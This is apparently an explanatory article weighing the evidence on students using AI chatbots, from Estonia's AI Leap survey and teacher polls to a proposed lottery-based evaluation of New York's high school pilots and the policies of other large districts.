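Estonia has provided more data on its special version of ChatGPT for older students, though not on test scores. Brookings reported that after the first year of the program, called AI Leap, teachers said they saved an average of 1.8 hours a week on administrative work. Forty-four percent said the tool had helped them move from delivering knowledge toward teaching critical thinking. But the same teachers also reported having students who couldn't explain their work.

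Students were less enthusiastic. They gave the tool a net promoter score of −27.5. Companies usually calculate this score by asking users how likely they are, from 0 to 10, to recommend a product, then subtracting the percentage who answer 0 to 6 from the percentage who answer 9 or 10. If 15 percent of the students had been keen and 42.5 percent unimpressed, then:

net promoter score = 15 − 42.5 = −27.5

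This shows that many students didn't much like the tool, but it doesn't show that they learned little from it. In the English trial with 14- and 15-year-olds, students preferred the chatbot even though taking notes worked better. Many Estonian students also said they turned to AI before asking a teacher, and some worried about losing practice in communicating and solving problems together. Those worries are worth following up, but the survey had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AI caused the problems.

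*Harvard Taps 5,000 Studies*, Education Week's article on a new Harvard guide, reports that AI's effects can differ with a child's age and the skills the child is developing. This is a reason to have different rules for different grades. But the number of studies is a poor measure of how strong the evidence is. Walker and colleagues' November review found only 42 strong causal studies of students using AI, so most of the 5,000 probably addressed other questions or used weaker methods.

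The NPR/Ipsos poll of teachers has the same limit as the Estonian survey. Teachers see students' work every day, so their view that students mostly use AI as a shortcut deserves weight, but they can't observe how the same students would have done without AI. None of this newer evidence tests whether a ban improves learning.

### How New York could measure the results

New York's advisory coalition reports in April 2027, which is probably too early to judge any effect on test scores. New York State usually tests grades 3 to 8 in April and May, and results follow months later. The city also stopped student AI use in all of those grades at once, so it has no similar schools that kept using AI to compare against. It could compare its scores with those of other districts, but districts differ in many other ways.

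The high school pilots offer a better opportunity for comparison. Gould reports that any high school can apply and that officials choose among the applicants. If they pick the most enthusiastic schools, a later comparison will partly reflect their enthusiasm. If more schools apply than the city needs, officials could choose by lottery and compare the schools that win places with those that don't.

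The city has enough high school students for such a trial. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 400 students per group to detect when researchers assign students individually. Assigning whole schools takes more, because students at the same school tend to have similar scores. Suppose that each pilot has five classes of 25, or 125 students, and that 15 percent of the variation in scores lies between schools. Then:

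students needed per group = 400 × (1 + 124 × 0.15) = 7,840

schools needed per group = 7,840 ÷ 125 ≈ 63

Adjusting for students' earlier scores would reduce those numbers. The pilots can include up to 50,000 students, enough to test at least one product properly. The city would learn whether its chosen product helps teenagers, but not whether a seven-year-old should use an AI reading tutor.

### Chicago and other large districts

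Outside New York and Los Angeles, the largest districts were still allowing or encouraging AI in mid-September. Chicago let students use age-appropriate, district-approved tools. Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas, had a similar policy. Miami-Dade, which had one of the country's largest rollouts of AI for students, was developing guidelines, according to Oliveira. In an IBM survey he cites, 76 percent of middle school teachers and 73 percent of high school teachers said they used AI in their classrooms every week. IBM sells AI, and the figures don't separate teachers' use from students'.

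Stateline's *The country's two largest school districts have restricted AI for students* (2026) suggested that Chicago might follow New York and Los Angeles, because many of its school board candidates had signed the moratorium pledge. Chicago elected all 21 board members in November, and they take office in January 2027. A moratorium would need 11 votes if every member voted. Even members who didn't sign the pledge will face a decision about AI that month, when Google's new terms are due to begin.
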